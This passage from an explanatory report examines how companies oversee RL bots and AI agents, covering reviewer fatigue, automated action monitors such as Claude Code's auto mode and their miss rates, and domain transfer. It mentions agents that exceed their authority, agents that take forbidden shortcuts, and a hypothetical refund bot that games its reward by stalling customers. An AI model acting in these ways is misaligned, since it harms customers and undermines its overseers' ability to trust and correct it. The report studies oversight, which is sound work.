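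Decommissioning does the same for a whole bot. The retailer should withdraw the bot's keys, standing rules and any authority it has passed to sub-agents before shutting it down, because switching off a program does not cancel its credentials. This is easier if every permission includes a record of the grant it came from, as Zhang and Zhang recommend for sub-agents. Otherwise, someone has to search every connected system for remaining permissions. Decommissioning needs no new technology, since companies already cancel the accounts of employees who leave, but companies do need to know which bots they have.

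### Rules over whole sequences

All these limits can fail if a bot carries out a large action as several small ones. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a $200 dinner service. The bot's limit is $50, so the customer makes four $50 claims, and the bot pays them all. Each payment is within the bot's authority, but the supervisor should have decided whether to refund the full $200.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that many of the violations companies care about consist of sequences of actions. An agent may be doing its job when it reads a customer database or sends an email outside the company, but if it reads the database and then sends the email, it may be leaking the data. Ordinary access control can forbid either action altogether, but it usually doesn't account for what the agent did before.

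They would instead use a rule that gives each proposed action a probability of violating the company's requirements, based on the action itself, which agent proposed it, what that agent has done so far and the current state of the organisation. Depending on the probability, the system could allow the action, block it or ask a person. The retailer's version might add up what each customer has received in the past 30 days and send the second $50 claim to the supervisor.

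Sequence rules can also cover several agents. A bank may have one agent that advises on confidential deals and another that trades shares, with a rule against passing information between them. If the adviser delegates a task to the trader, they may break that rule together even though each stays within its own permissions. The bank can detect this only if it keeps both agents' histories in one place.

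Kaptein and colleagues offer a conceptual framework without experimental results. They list the calibration of the probabilities as an open problem. It is a serious one, because a rule that flags too many harmless sequences will send the supervisor too many requests to handle. A running total for each customer avoids this problem because it needs no probability, but it would not catch a fraudster who uses four names.

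### How well premise 2 holds up

Decision rights tend to grow without review where nothing prevents it. The evidence is strong for coding agents, whose users collect broad permissions and rarely seem to remove them. The Kiro case suggests that even a company with Amazon's technical skill can overlook what an agent can do. For RL bots in other kinds of business, the best evidence is Saxena's report of conversations with banks, which is plausible but thin.

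The growth is not inevitable, though, and the dependable remedies are the simplest ones. A payment system can refuse anything above $100, and a company can require anyone who raises a limit to compare it with the one the committee originally approved. Neither remedy needs proof about evolving agents. Schemes that try to adjust limits safely, giving a bot more authority when it deserves it and less when conditions change, are less tested. Until someone has tried them in a working business, the retailer would do better to keep the limit low, even though customers with a broken $140 blender would have to wait for the supervisor.

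## Whether reviewers can keep up with the number of actions

A payment system can apply a $50 limit to any number of claims, but someone still has to judge whether the payments under that limit are right. Premise 3 of the argument about growth is that bots' actions multiply faster than people's capacity to review them. Reviewers can run out of time, or have enough time and still overlook mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents and older kinds of automation, not from RL bots in particular. That matters little for the workload, because 400 claims take as long to read however the bot learned to decide them.

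### Thirty reviewers for twelve bots

Suppose software flags 2% of the refund bot's 20,000 daily claims as doubtful, and a person needs three minutes to check each one. Checking the 400 flagged claims takes 20 hours a day, or two and a half full-time reviewers. If the retailer runs twelve bots with the same workload, checking takes 240 hours a day, or 30 full-time reviewers. The retailer needs 42 reviewers if the bots run seven days a week and each reviewer works five.

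The retailer can probably afford this. Without the bot, it would need 125 clerks to decide all 20,000 claims at three minutes each, so it pays one reviewer for every 50 clerks it would otherwise need. Review falls behind when a company budgets for more bots but not for more reviewers. If claims grow tenfold and the review team stays the same size, the team can check only 0.2% of claims instead of 2%. Someone then has to set the software to flag fewer claims, and may see this as only a technical adjustment.

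*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a software company through this kind of growth. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

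The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, people still commented on roughly two-thirds more of them than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before, which suggests that each person had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

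Delays were a poor measure of the problem. They grew during 2025, then shrank in 2026 mainly because more changes skipped full human review. Changes that did get a human comment still took longer than before the growth began. Reid and colleagues call this *oversight saturation* and warn that it can exist unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to disproportionately more bug fixes in the following two weeks. These measures can't detect undiscovered faults. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI tools and many new code repositories. Its experience supports the claim that output can grow faster than people can review it, but doesn't show that more serious errors got through as a result.

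### Why attention fails too

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are bad at supervising machines that usually work. It discusses chemical plants and aircraft, and draws on experiments in which people watched for rare events. Even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

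A company often automates a decision because a computer makes it faster or better than a person can, and then asks a person to check the computer. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The person can't repeat the computer's reasoning in the time available, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

Reviewers' judgment also fades without practice. The retailer's present supervisor may have spent years handling claims before the bot was introduced, but a successor who has only checked the bot's work will have examined far fewer forged receipts. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training their human operators.

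Even experts who are looking for mistakes miss a larger share of them when they are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of the images radiologists saw in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but radiologists would presumably take more care in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

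*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in research on searches for rare problems, people mostly can still tell problems from normal cases but demand stronger evidence before they report one. In several of the experiments it reviews, telling people after each case whether they were right made this worse, because they kept seeing that problems were rare. If the same holds for refunds, improving the bot will make its reviewers less likely to catch each remaining mistake.

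People also tend to accept what an automated system suggests and discount evidence against it, a habit called *automation bias*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. If the refund supervisor can approve a claim with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the retailer is encouraging this bias.

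Experience with AI agents doesn't seem to help people catch faults in the agents' work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect, and the researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. Advanced programmers did so 57% of the time and beginners 17%, but people who had used AI agents more did no better than others.

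In 79% of the cases where participants missed a fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A company therefore can't find out whether its reviewers are effective by asking them. A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task directly after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, and some tasks were harder than others, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

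Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on fixing the code, so careful checking may not take quite twice as long. But if checking a refund claim properly takes six minutes instead of three, the retailer needs 60 reviewers for its twelve bots.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They recommend training reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotating them, preserving their skill in the underlying work, and deliberately slowing them down at important points, but they do not test these measures. The retailer might have each reviewer spend the first hour of the day deciding 20 claims without seeing the bot's recommendation. That would keep reviewers in practice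 and give the retailer human decisions to compare with the bot's.

They also warn of a feedback loop that matters especially for RL bots. If the retailer uses reviewers' approvals as a reward, a tired reviewer who approves a mistake rewards the bot for it, and the next version will make that mistake more often.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms, a duty that some laws also impose on companies. Green concluded that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for flawed systems. Green would require an agency to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. A company could apply the same standard by testing its reviewers on cases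 with known answers.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran a test of this kind before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Auto mode automatically checks Claude Code's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command didn't run even if the tester approved it.

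Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the share auto mode blocked stayed the same.

The results also suggest that adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands instead of 89.0%.

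Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the results to explain its decision about auto mode. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose mistake could delete customers' data. Real users might well catch more than 13.6% for that reason. But the artificial setting alone does not easily explain why the testers did so much worse after 50 requests, and this decline fits the older research on attention.

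Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

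This comparison is more realistic but is weaker evidence about the cause. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced ten harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 420 automatic ones. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally harmful. The experiment avoids both problems because the testers and auto mode received the same commands.

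### Plans and single requests

Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action.

Much of this gap may not be due to carelessness. Most single actions are harmless, so 3% could be close to the right rate. A user may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. Still, people clearly read plans and disagree with them, whereas the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, before any work starts, and they know best what they wanted, while commands come up in the middle of a task and often take technical knowledge to understand.

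It therefore makes sense to ask people about purposes and limits, and to leave most individual actions to software. But an agent with a good plan may still behave badly. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. In Cao and colleagues' stress test, agents given acceptable tasks often took forbidden shortcuts to complete them.

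The refund bot doesn't write plans, but the retailer can give managers something similar by summarising how each new version behaves. Suppose the summary shows that the new version asks for a second photograph in 30% of broken-mug claims, up from 4%. A manager would probably want to know why before releasing it, even though each request looks reasonable on its own.

### What an AI reviewer would let through

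Auto mode's 89% means little without its false-alarm rate, since a check that blocked everything would score 100%. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The AI reviewer also missed 17% of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic tested only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

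Suppose an AI reviewer made errors at the same rates on refunds, and that 1% of the bot's 20,000 daily decisions were wrong. The reviewer would stop 166 of the 200 wrong decisions and let 34 through. It would also stop about 79 correct ones, leaving people with 245 decisions to check, which would take about 12 hours at three minutes each. At $40 a mistake, the 34 that got through would cost $1,360 a day. With twelve such bots, about 400 wrong decisions would get through each day, and checking the stopped ones would keep 18 people busy.

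About two-thirds of the claims in that queue would be real mistakes, compared with 1% of the bot's full output. If people overlook problems mainly when problems are rare, a good filter should help reviewers catch more of the mistakes they see and give them less to read. The advantage shrinks as the bot improves. If only 0.1% of its decisions were wrong, about one in six queued claims would be a real mistake.

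A company can make the reviewer stricter. Anthropic's system first runs a fast filter, which on its own missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter blocks. If the retailer used only the fast filter, each day it would catch about 21 more wrong refunds, but its staff would spend 81 more hours checking claims, or nearly four hours for each $40 mistake. That would not be worth it for refunds, but it might be for actions that nobody can reverse.

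These rates come from coding, and an AI reviewer could do much better or worse on refunds. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the system on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed a far larger share of overreaching actions. Anthropic describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". But its experiment suggests that careful human review is scarce, so a company should find out how much careful review its staff actually do before rejecting an AI reviewer.

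If an RL bot's reward includes passing the AI reviewer's check, training can also make the reviewer's error rates worse. The retailer should therefore keep at least one check out of the reward and remeasure the reviewer's error rates after each retraining.

### Choosing what people should look at

Several AI companies now want people to review fewer actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approving every action is already showing strain. It cites Microsoft's response to a US government consultation, which argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Claude Code sorts actions similarly. It lets an agent read files and make edits inside the user's own project, where the user can reverse them, and sends most other actions to the AI reviewer.

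Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to show how reviewing less could be safer. An automated filter scored 125 actions by a coding agent and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer, who caught every dangerous action at first and then began to tire. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 actions, loses two percentage points with each further one, and reaches the minimum of 20% after 65. Sending this reviewer everything let 57% of the dangerous actions through. Sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through, even though the filter passed some dangerous actions without review.

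Turan assumed reviewers' fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so a company can't use the numbers to decide how many actions to send for review. The result also depends on a filter that can separate risky actions from safe ones to some degree. But the reasoning is sound if reviewers do tire, and Anthropic's testers got worse over a session. The retailer should therefore limit both how many claims it flags and how many each person reviews in a day.

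Sorting actions by risk fails when harm builds up across actions that each look safe. A request for another photograph costs no money and is easy to reverse, so it would go in the lowest tier, where no one would look at it. If the refund bot learned to delay claims with such requests until customers gave up, tiered review would miss it.

Random sampling covers the low tiers too. The sample needn't grow with the number of claims, so premise 3 fails for common mistakes. But the workload grows with the number of different bots, because reviewers learn little about one bot from a sample of another's decisions. Reviewing 100 claims a day for each of twelve bots would take 60 hours a day.

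Sampling also works less well if reviewers miss what is in front of them. If a share p of decisions is wrong and the reviewer recognises a share s of the wrong ones, the chance of finding at least one mistake in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ

When 1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer checking a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of catching at least one mistake, as calculated earlier, but only if they recognise every mistake they see. If they recognise only 39% of mistakes, as participants did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the chance falls to 32%. If they recognise 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance is 13% for one sample and about 50% for five daily samples combined.

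The retailer can measure s, the share of false claims its team catches, by planting false claims of its own. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could audit radiologists this way, and none of the radiologists in their study reported recognising an inserted case. Eight planted claims among each day's 400 would take 24 minutes to review, and after a month the retailer would know s to within about six percentage points. The planted claims would have to resemble real fraud, or the estimate would be too high.

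Planted cases are better for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that, in much of the research, people's tendency to miss rare targets has been hard to reduce. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding planted cases was no better at helping people find cancers than having two people read each image. A second reader would double the retailer's review hours, so it would make sense only for the largest claims.

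An after-the-fact audit examines outcomes across all the bot's decisions, including how many customers stopped replying and how many claims stayed open. Software can count these outcomes for two million claims almost as easily as for 20,000, so the reviewers' workload depends mainly on how many questions they ask. An audit is the best way to find the photograph problem, which is visible only as a pattern. But it comes too late for decisions that nobody can undo, and it can cover only what the company thought to record.

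The retailer needs all these methods because each one finds mistakes that the others miss. It could have people approve the few claims that are large or hard to reverse, review a sample of the rest, and audit the totals every week. A rare, serious mistake that looks like a small routine payment could still go unnoticed, and there would be more of these mistakes as volume grew. Premise 3 is right about that kind of mistake, and a low ceiling on the bot's authority protects against it better than another reviewer would.

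The company that He and colleagues studied kept up its pace by letting more changes skip human review. A company can instead slow the bot down. Suppose a wave of fraud triples the flagged refund claims to 1,200 a day while the team can still check only 400. If the payment system holds every flagged claim until a person has checked it, the queue will grow by two days' work each day. Customers will soon complain, and managers will have to hire more reviewers or openly decide to check fewer claims.

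## What changes when a bot moves to another department or industry

Once a retailer has found a workable way to review its refund bot, another department may soon want to use the bot too. Copying the software takes minutes, but engineers trained the bot on refunds, and managers chose its limits, pass marks and review samples for refunds. The copy's safety depends on whether the new job shares the features of the old job that made the bot workable.

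### Five conditions

Five conditions seem to matter most, and some of them appeared in the deployments that Rawat documented. These conditions help the people who oversee a bot as much as the engineers who train it.

If a bot has a *narrow range of actions*, a person can list everything it might do and decide whether the company could tolerate the worst of it. *Quick feedback* means that the result of a decision arrives before the bot has made many more like it. Errors are *reversible* if the company can correct them before they do lasting harm. A *faithful simulator or good records* let engineers estimate what an action would do before the bot tries it on customers. The records must include the actions a new policy might choose, so their variety matters more than their number. The reward must *measure the outcome*, so that a higher score means a better result.

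The refund bot meets most of these conditions. It has four possible actions, a typical mistake costs about $40, and the retailer can still pay a customer the bot wrongly refused. The reward is its weakest point, because the bot could score well by asking for photographs until customers gave up.

### DoorDash's dispatch controller

DoorDash provides the best evidence that a bot can make a huge number of decisions without opening a gap in oversight. About every 20 seconds, an older program called the optimiser assigns couriers to orders. It weighs speed against *batching*, which means giving one courier several orders on the same trip. DoorDash used to set this trade-off with a fixed weight on speed. Now, before each round of assignments, a bot for each store multiplies that weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2.

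Suppose two orders are ready at the same restaurant. Sending one courier with both would make the second customer wait four minutes longer, and the optimiser counts an extra courier trip as 4.5 minutes of waiting. At a multiplier of 1.0, the wait counts as 4 minutes, so the optimiser batches the orders. At 1.2, it counts as 4.8 minutes, so the optimiser sends two couriers. The bot never picks a courier, and the optimiser still enforces the rules about which assignments are possible.

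The state consists of three numbers for each store: how many deliveries are outstanding, how long couriers typically wait there, and how scarce couriers are nearby. All the stores share one policy, a neural network so small that training sets only about 420 numbers. The reward arrives after the deliveries are finished:

reward = −average of (α × delivery time + β × excess courier time)

Delivery time is the time from the order to the drop-off. Excess courier time is the time from when the courier accepts the order to the drop-off, minus the time a direct trip from the restaurant to the customer takes. If someone orders at 6:00, the courier accepts at 6:10 and arrives at 6:35, and the direct trip takes 12 minutes, the delivery time is 35 minutes and the excess courier time is 13. The average covers a whole region because stores share couriers, so one store's choice can delay orders from nearby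 stores.

Before deployment, Wu and colleagues checked how the policy responded to different values of α and β. When they gave speed more weight, the bot chose higher multipliers, as they intended. They settled on α = 0.9 because it produced a mix of multipliers instead of almost always favouring speed or batching.

Ordinary logs could not show the effects of the other four multipliers, because the old weight was fixed. DoorDash therefore experimented in 0.5% of its regions, about 20 out of 4,000, and randomly chose a new set every two hours. For about two days, the bots in those regions picked multipliers at random. Engineers trained a first policy on the results, then ran a second round of about two days in which that policy made half the choices and the rest were random. The two rounds produced about 3.5 million records.

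To discourage offline training from overrating actions that the records hardly cover, the engineers added a penalty for each record:

penalty = log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q is the bot's estimate of the return from an action in state s, a is the action in the record, and the sum covers all five actions a′. If the recorded action has an estimate of 10 and the other four have 8, the penalty is about 0.4. If training raises one of the other estimates to 15, the penalty rises to about 5, so training will keep that high estimate only if there is strong evidence for it elsewhere in the records.

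DoorDash then tested the policy for two weeks in about 4,000 regions. Every two hours, it randomly assigned each region to the bot or to the old fixed weight. With the bot, the share of batched deliveries rose by 0.495 percentage points, from a base of 47.5%. Couriers spent 1.26 seconds less on each delivery and waited 0.86 seconds less at restaurants. Delivery time rose by 0.97 seconds, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The share of deliveries more than 20 minutes late did not change significantly overall, but it fell slightly at dinner time.

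The 1.26 seconds saved is about 0.1% of a courier's time on a delivery, but it adds up to 350 hours per million deliveries. It is less clear whether the bot increased its reward. If α and β add up to one, the measured changes imply a slightly lower reward than before, although that could also be due to chance. DoorDash judged the bot by several measures besides the reward, so it could see what effects the bot was having.

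Wu and colleagues estimate that full use would involve about 173 million store-level choices a day. Nobody could review those one by one, but scale alone opens no gap in oversight here. DoorDash's engineers can chart how often the bot picks each multiplier and compare regions with and without it. Setting every multiplier to 1.0 would bring back the old system at the next round of assignments. A late delivery can't be undone, but one wrong multiplier usually wastes only seconds. Going from 20 regions to 4,000 increases the number of decisions 200-fold, but engineers still have the same five choices to understand.

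One limit on this conclusion is that the reward averages over a region, so it gives only a noisy signal about which store's choice helped. Wu and colleagues also warn that the policy's reliability depends heavily on the market staying stable after deployment, and they monitor for distribution shift. They do not report what would happen if every store chose 0.8 during a storm, which is possible because all the stores share one policy. The reward also leaves out couriers' pay, and a two-week trial would not show whether more batching eventually drives couriers away. Wu and colleagues recommend monitoring couriers' workload and deciding in advance when to return to the old system.

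### Cooling, one building at a time

Cooling a large building also suits RL, because the reward can be energy use and sensors provide readings every few minutes. It shows more clearly than dispatch what happens when a bot moves. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how DeepMind and Google created BCOOLER by adapting an algorithm for cooling Google's data centres to two other sites, a university campus and a site combining shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

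The new sites had several chillers to coordinate, and demand changed as people came and went. BCOOLER adjusted 12 controls every five minutes. It had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and another 24 on the sensor readings those actions would produce. The operator had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could take control, and either company could switch it off. BCOOLER and the usual controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

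BCOOLER required a lot of work specific to each building. Facility managers could tell when something was wrong, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of the limits they supplied conflicted, so BCOOLER sometimes had no permitted action. The old controller had left less than a year of records, and many of its actions never varied because it followed fixed rules. A model trained on those records predicted energy use well but took no account of the controller's actions, so it was useless for choosing them. The team got better results by training only on BCOOLER's own data, which was more varied, even though there was about a tenth as much of it.

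BCOOLER also learned to work around a faulty sensor. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so BCOOLER set that chiller to 47°F to deliver water at the 45°F limit. That saved energy, but it shows that a policy can depend on one building's quirks. The same setting would break the limit in a building whose sensors agreed.

Luo and colleagues concluded that no standard RL algorithm would work without such changes, and that large-scale use would require much less engineering per building. But a checklist of data faults from the first site made the second much quicker to prepare.

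Meta has gone further by moving its bot among buildings it designed itself. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a bot that sets only the amount of air the fans supply. Engineers train it in a simulator that uses a building's shape, materials and equipment to calculate how the building responds to weather and server load. They can therefore prepare a bot for a new data centre before the site has any operating history. In a pilot that began in 2021, the bot cut fan energy use by an average of 20% and water use by an average of 4%. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet. Most of its newest data centres for AI use liquid cooling, so the results from air-cooled sites do not cover them.

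A commercial data centre in China introduced a bot more gradually. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained the bot on the site's own records without a simulator. The operator first let it control four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. Over 2,000 hours of tests it never broke a temperature limit, and the cooling units used 14% to 21% less energy relative to the servers' use. That figure excludes the equipment that chills the water, and the bot tended to slow the fans and use slightly more cold water, so the saving for the whole cooling system was probably smaller.

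Zhan and colleagues also compared methods on a small test site with 22 servers. One was conservative Q-learning, the source of the penalty that DoorDash uses to keep its dispatch bot cautious. Conservative Q-learning saved energy on the test site but let the room get too warm too often. The penalty discourages actions that are rare in the records, whether or not they would overheat the room. A method that is cautious enough for choosing among five multipliers can therefore be unsafe for controlling fans and valves.

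Savings at one site are not reliably repeated at another either. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that the double-digit figures companies report are not always comparable and may be of little use to an operator assessing its own site. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of up to 4.09%, but these were measured in a detailed simulation of a data centre, not in the building itself. The paper describes RL in full-scale data centres as still at an early stage and cites surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

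Keeping a bot simple can limit what it does, but it can also make the bot easier for people to judge. The data-centre company Equinix deliberately gave its cooling model few inputs and had it make only small changes to airflow. According to Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026), the company could not have told which changes were saving energy if it had tried to optimise everything at once.

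### An agent trained in an invented company

Language-model agents seem to have an advantage when they move, because skills learned in one job can help in another. Surge AI, a company that builds training environments, tested this in a simulated customer-support department at an invented retailer of computer parts. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation, called Corecraft, which has more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and the like. An agent has 23 tools for searching the records and changing some of them, for example by processing a return.

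Mehta and colleagues used 1,000 Corecraft tasks to train GLM 4.6, an openly available language model. The model attempted each task 16 times, each time in its own copy of the company, so nothing it did could harm anyone. Another language model then marked the final answer against a checklist written by experts. The reward was

reward = criteria met ÷ all criteria

After one pass through the training tasks, the model fully completed 36.8% of 150 tasks that it had not trained on, up from 25.4%.

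The model also improved outside Corecraft. Its success rate rose from 68.7% to 76.1% on simulated customer service for a different retailer, and from 91.0% to 95.5% on a test of whether it could call several software tools correctly at once. The hardest test was Toolathlon, a set of 108 long tasks across 32 applications. These tasks, such as grading coursework and managing servers, have little to do with computer parts. The model's success rate there rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts nearly doubled, from 9.3% to 17.6%.

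Some of what the model learned was general, such as carrying out steps in the right order and applying dates and conditions correctly. The trained model still failed about three-quarters of its attempts at Toolathlon tasks. It did worst on tasks using the note-taking program Notion and on monitoring and operations, where it solved no task in all three attempts. Those two categories contain only nine tasks, so they are weak evidence about any particular department. Mehta and colleagues trained only one model and did not test which features of Corecraft produced the gains.

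These tests measured the model's competence far more than whether it stayed within its authority. The customer-service test requires applying a shop's rules, but Mehta and colleagues do not report how often the trained model looked at a record or used a tool without permission. The reward could also teach bad priorities. It gives partial credit, so an answer that meets nine of ten criteria earns 0.9 even if the one it misses is the refund amount. The judge marks only the final answer, so the model would probably lose no reward for opening a private record it didn't need.

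The trained model also took more turns per task on Toolathlon, averaging 33 compared with 28 before training. Mehta and colleagues suggest that it was checking its work more thoroughly. That may be true, but someone reviewing its actions would have about a fifth more of them to read.

An agent's reward is harder to transfer than its skills. Scale AI, which sells custom agents, presents RL as a way to avoid writing special logic for every job, but it says in Jenks and Denton's *Training the Next Generation of Enterprise Agents* (2025) that its engineers work with each customer's experts to design the reward for each task. A company that reuses an agent without repeating that work will be using a definition of success designed for another business.

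### Choosing treatments from old records

Medicine doesn't meet several of the five conditions. A hospital can't let a bot try random doses on patients, so engineers nearly always train bots on records of what doctors did. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026) describes problems with the best-known example, the AI Clinician of 2018. Its developers trained it on intensive-care records, with a reward based on whether patients were alive 90 days later. It seemed to choose better treatments than doctors, but a later analysis found that its choices depended on how the developers had grouped patients' conditions, and that part of its apparent advantage came from the evaluation method.

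Engineers have to evaluate a bot that recommends treatment by estimating how patients would have done if doctors had followed its advice. A common method gives more weight to patients whose treatment matched that advice. If treatment involves ten decisions and doctors make the bot's choice half the time at each one, only one patient in 1,024 will have received the full treatment it advised. A hospital with 10,000 records would have about ten such patients, and one unexpected death among them would change the result considerably.

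Doctors also choose treatments for reasons that the records may leave out. If they give a strong drug mainly to patients who look very ill, the records will show more deaths among people who took it, even if the drug helps. DoorDash avoided this problem by choosing multipliers at random.

Waiting 90 days for a result makes learning slow, and survival is a noisy measure of whether a particular dose was right. *Beyond Prediction* (2025) notes that such outcomes also depend on things outside medical care, including patients' income and social position. The problem here is different from the refund bot's because the reward measures survival, which patients certainly want, but provides little evidence of which decision caused it.

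Current work reflects these difficulties. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, developed a more careful procedure for training and testing treatment policies and applied it to drugs that remove excess fluid from the body. They tested it in a simulation based on one hospital's records. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence* describes a bot that recommends treatments for a stomach infection. Its reward is unusually clear, because the treatment either succeeds or fails, but its developers say nobody should yet use it to decide on treatment for new patients. Researchers have also tried using RL to schedule radiotherapy for simulated tumours. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* concludes that moving such systems into clinics depends on reliable simulators,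 careful evaluation using records, and clinical tests focused on safety.

Some medical decisions suit RL better than others. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* argues that long-term illnesses offer more frequent decisions and results than intensive care does, which makes it easier to evaluate a policy from records. The type of decision therefore matters more than the industry. For now, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends using RL to advise doctors, not to replace their judgement. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the bot may initiate a treatment, but a doctor should ratify it.

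### The four cases compared

| Condition | DoorDash dispatch | Cooling | Corecraft agent | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range of actions | Yes: five multipliers | Mostly: from one setting to a few dozen | No: 23 tools and free text | Partly: a list of treatments, some dangerous |
| Quick feedback | Yes: about half an hour | Yes: usually minutes | Yes in training; uncertain with real customers | No: up to 90 days |
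| Reversible errors | Mostly: small, and new settings every 20 seconds | Mostly: the old controller can take over | Yes in training; in real use, depends on the tool | Often not |
| Faithful simulator or good records | Yes: randomised records | Varies by building | Yes for the invented company only | Weak: records of doctors' choices |
| Reward measures the outcome | Mostly: omits couriers' pay | Mostly: energy use, with temperature limits | Partly: an AI judge's checklist | Partly: survival has many causes |

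One failure can make another worse, so adding up the scores would be a mistake. A doctor's wrong prescription does more harm if nobody learns the result for three months. A bot with many possible actions needs more varied records, which are hardest to collect where errors can't be undone.

Companies can create some of these conditions themselves. DoorDash built a narrow set of actions into an existing program and ran experiments to get good records, and Meta built a simulator. An insurer or hospital could narrow a bot's actions in the same way, but it can't make a patient recover faster or a refused claim harmless.

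### The refund bot in the insurance department

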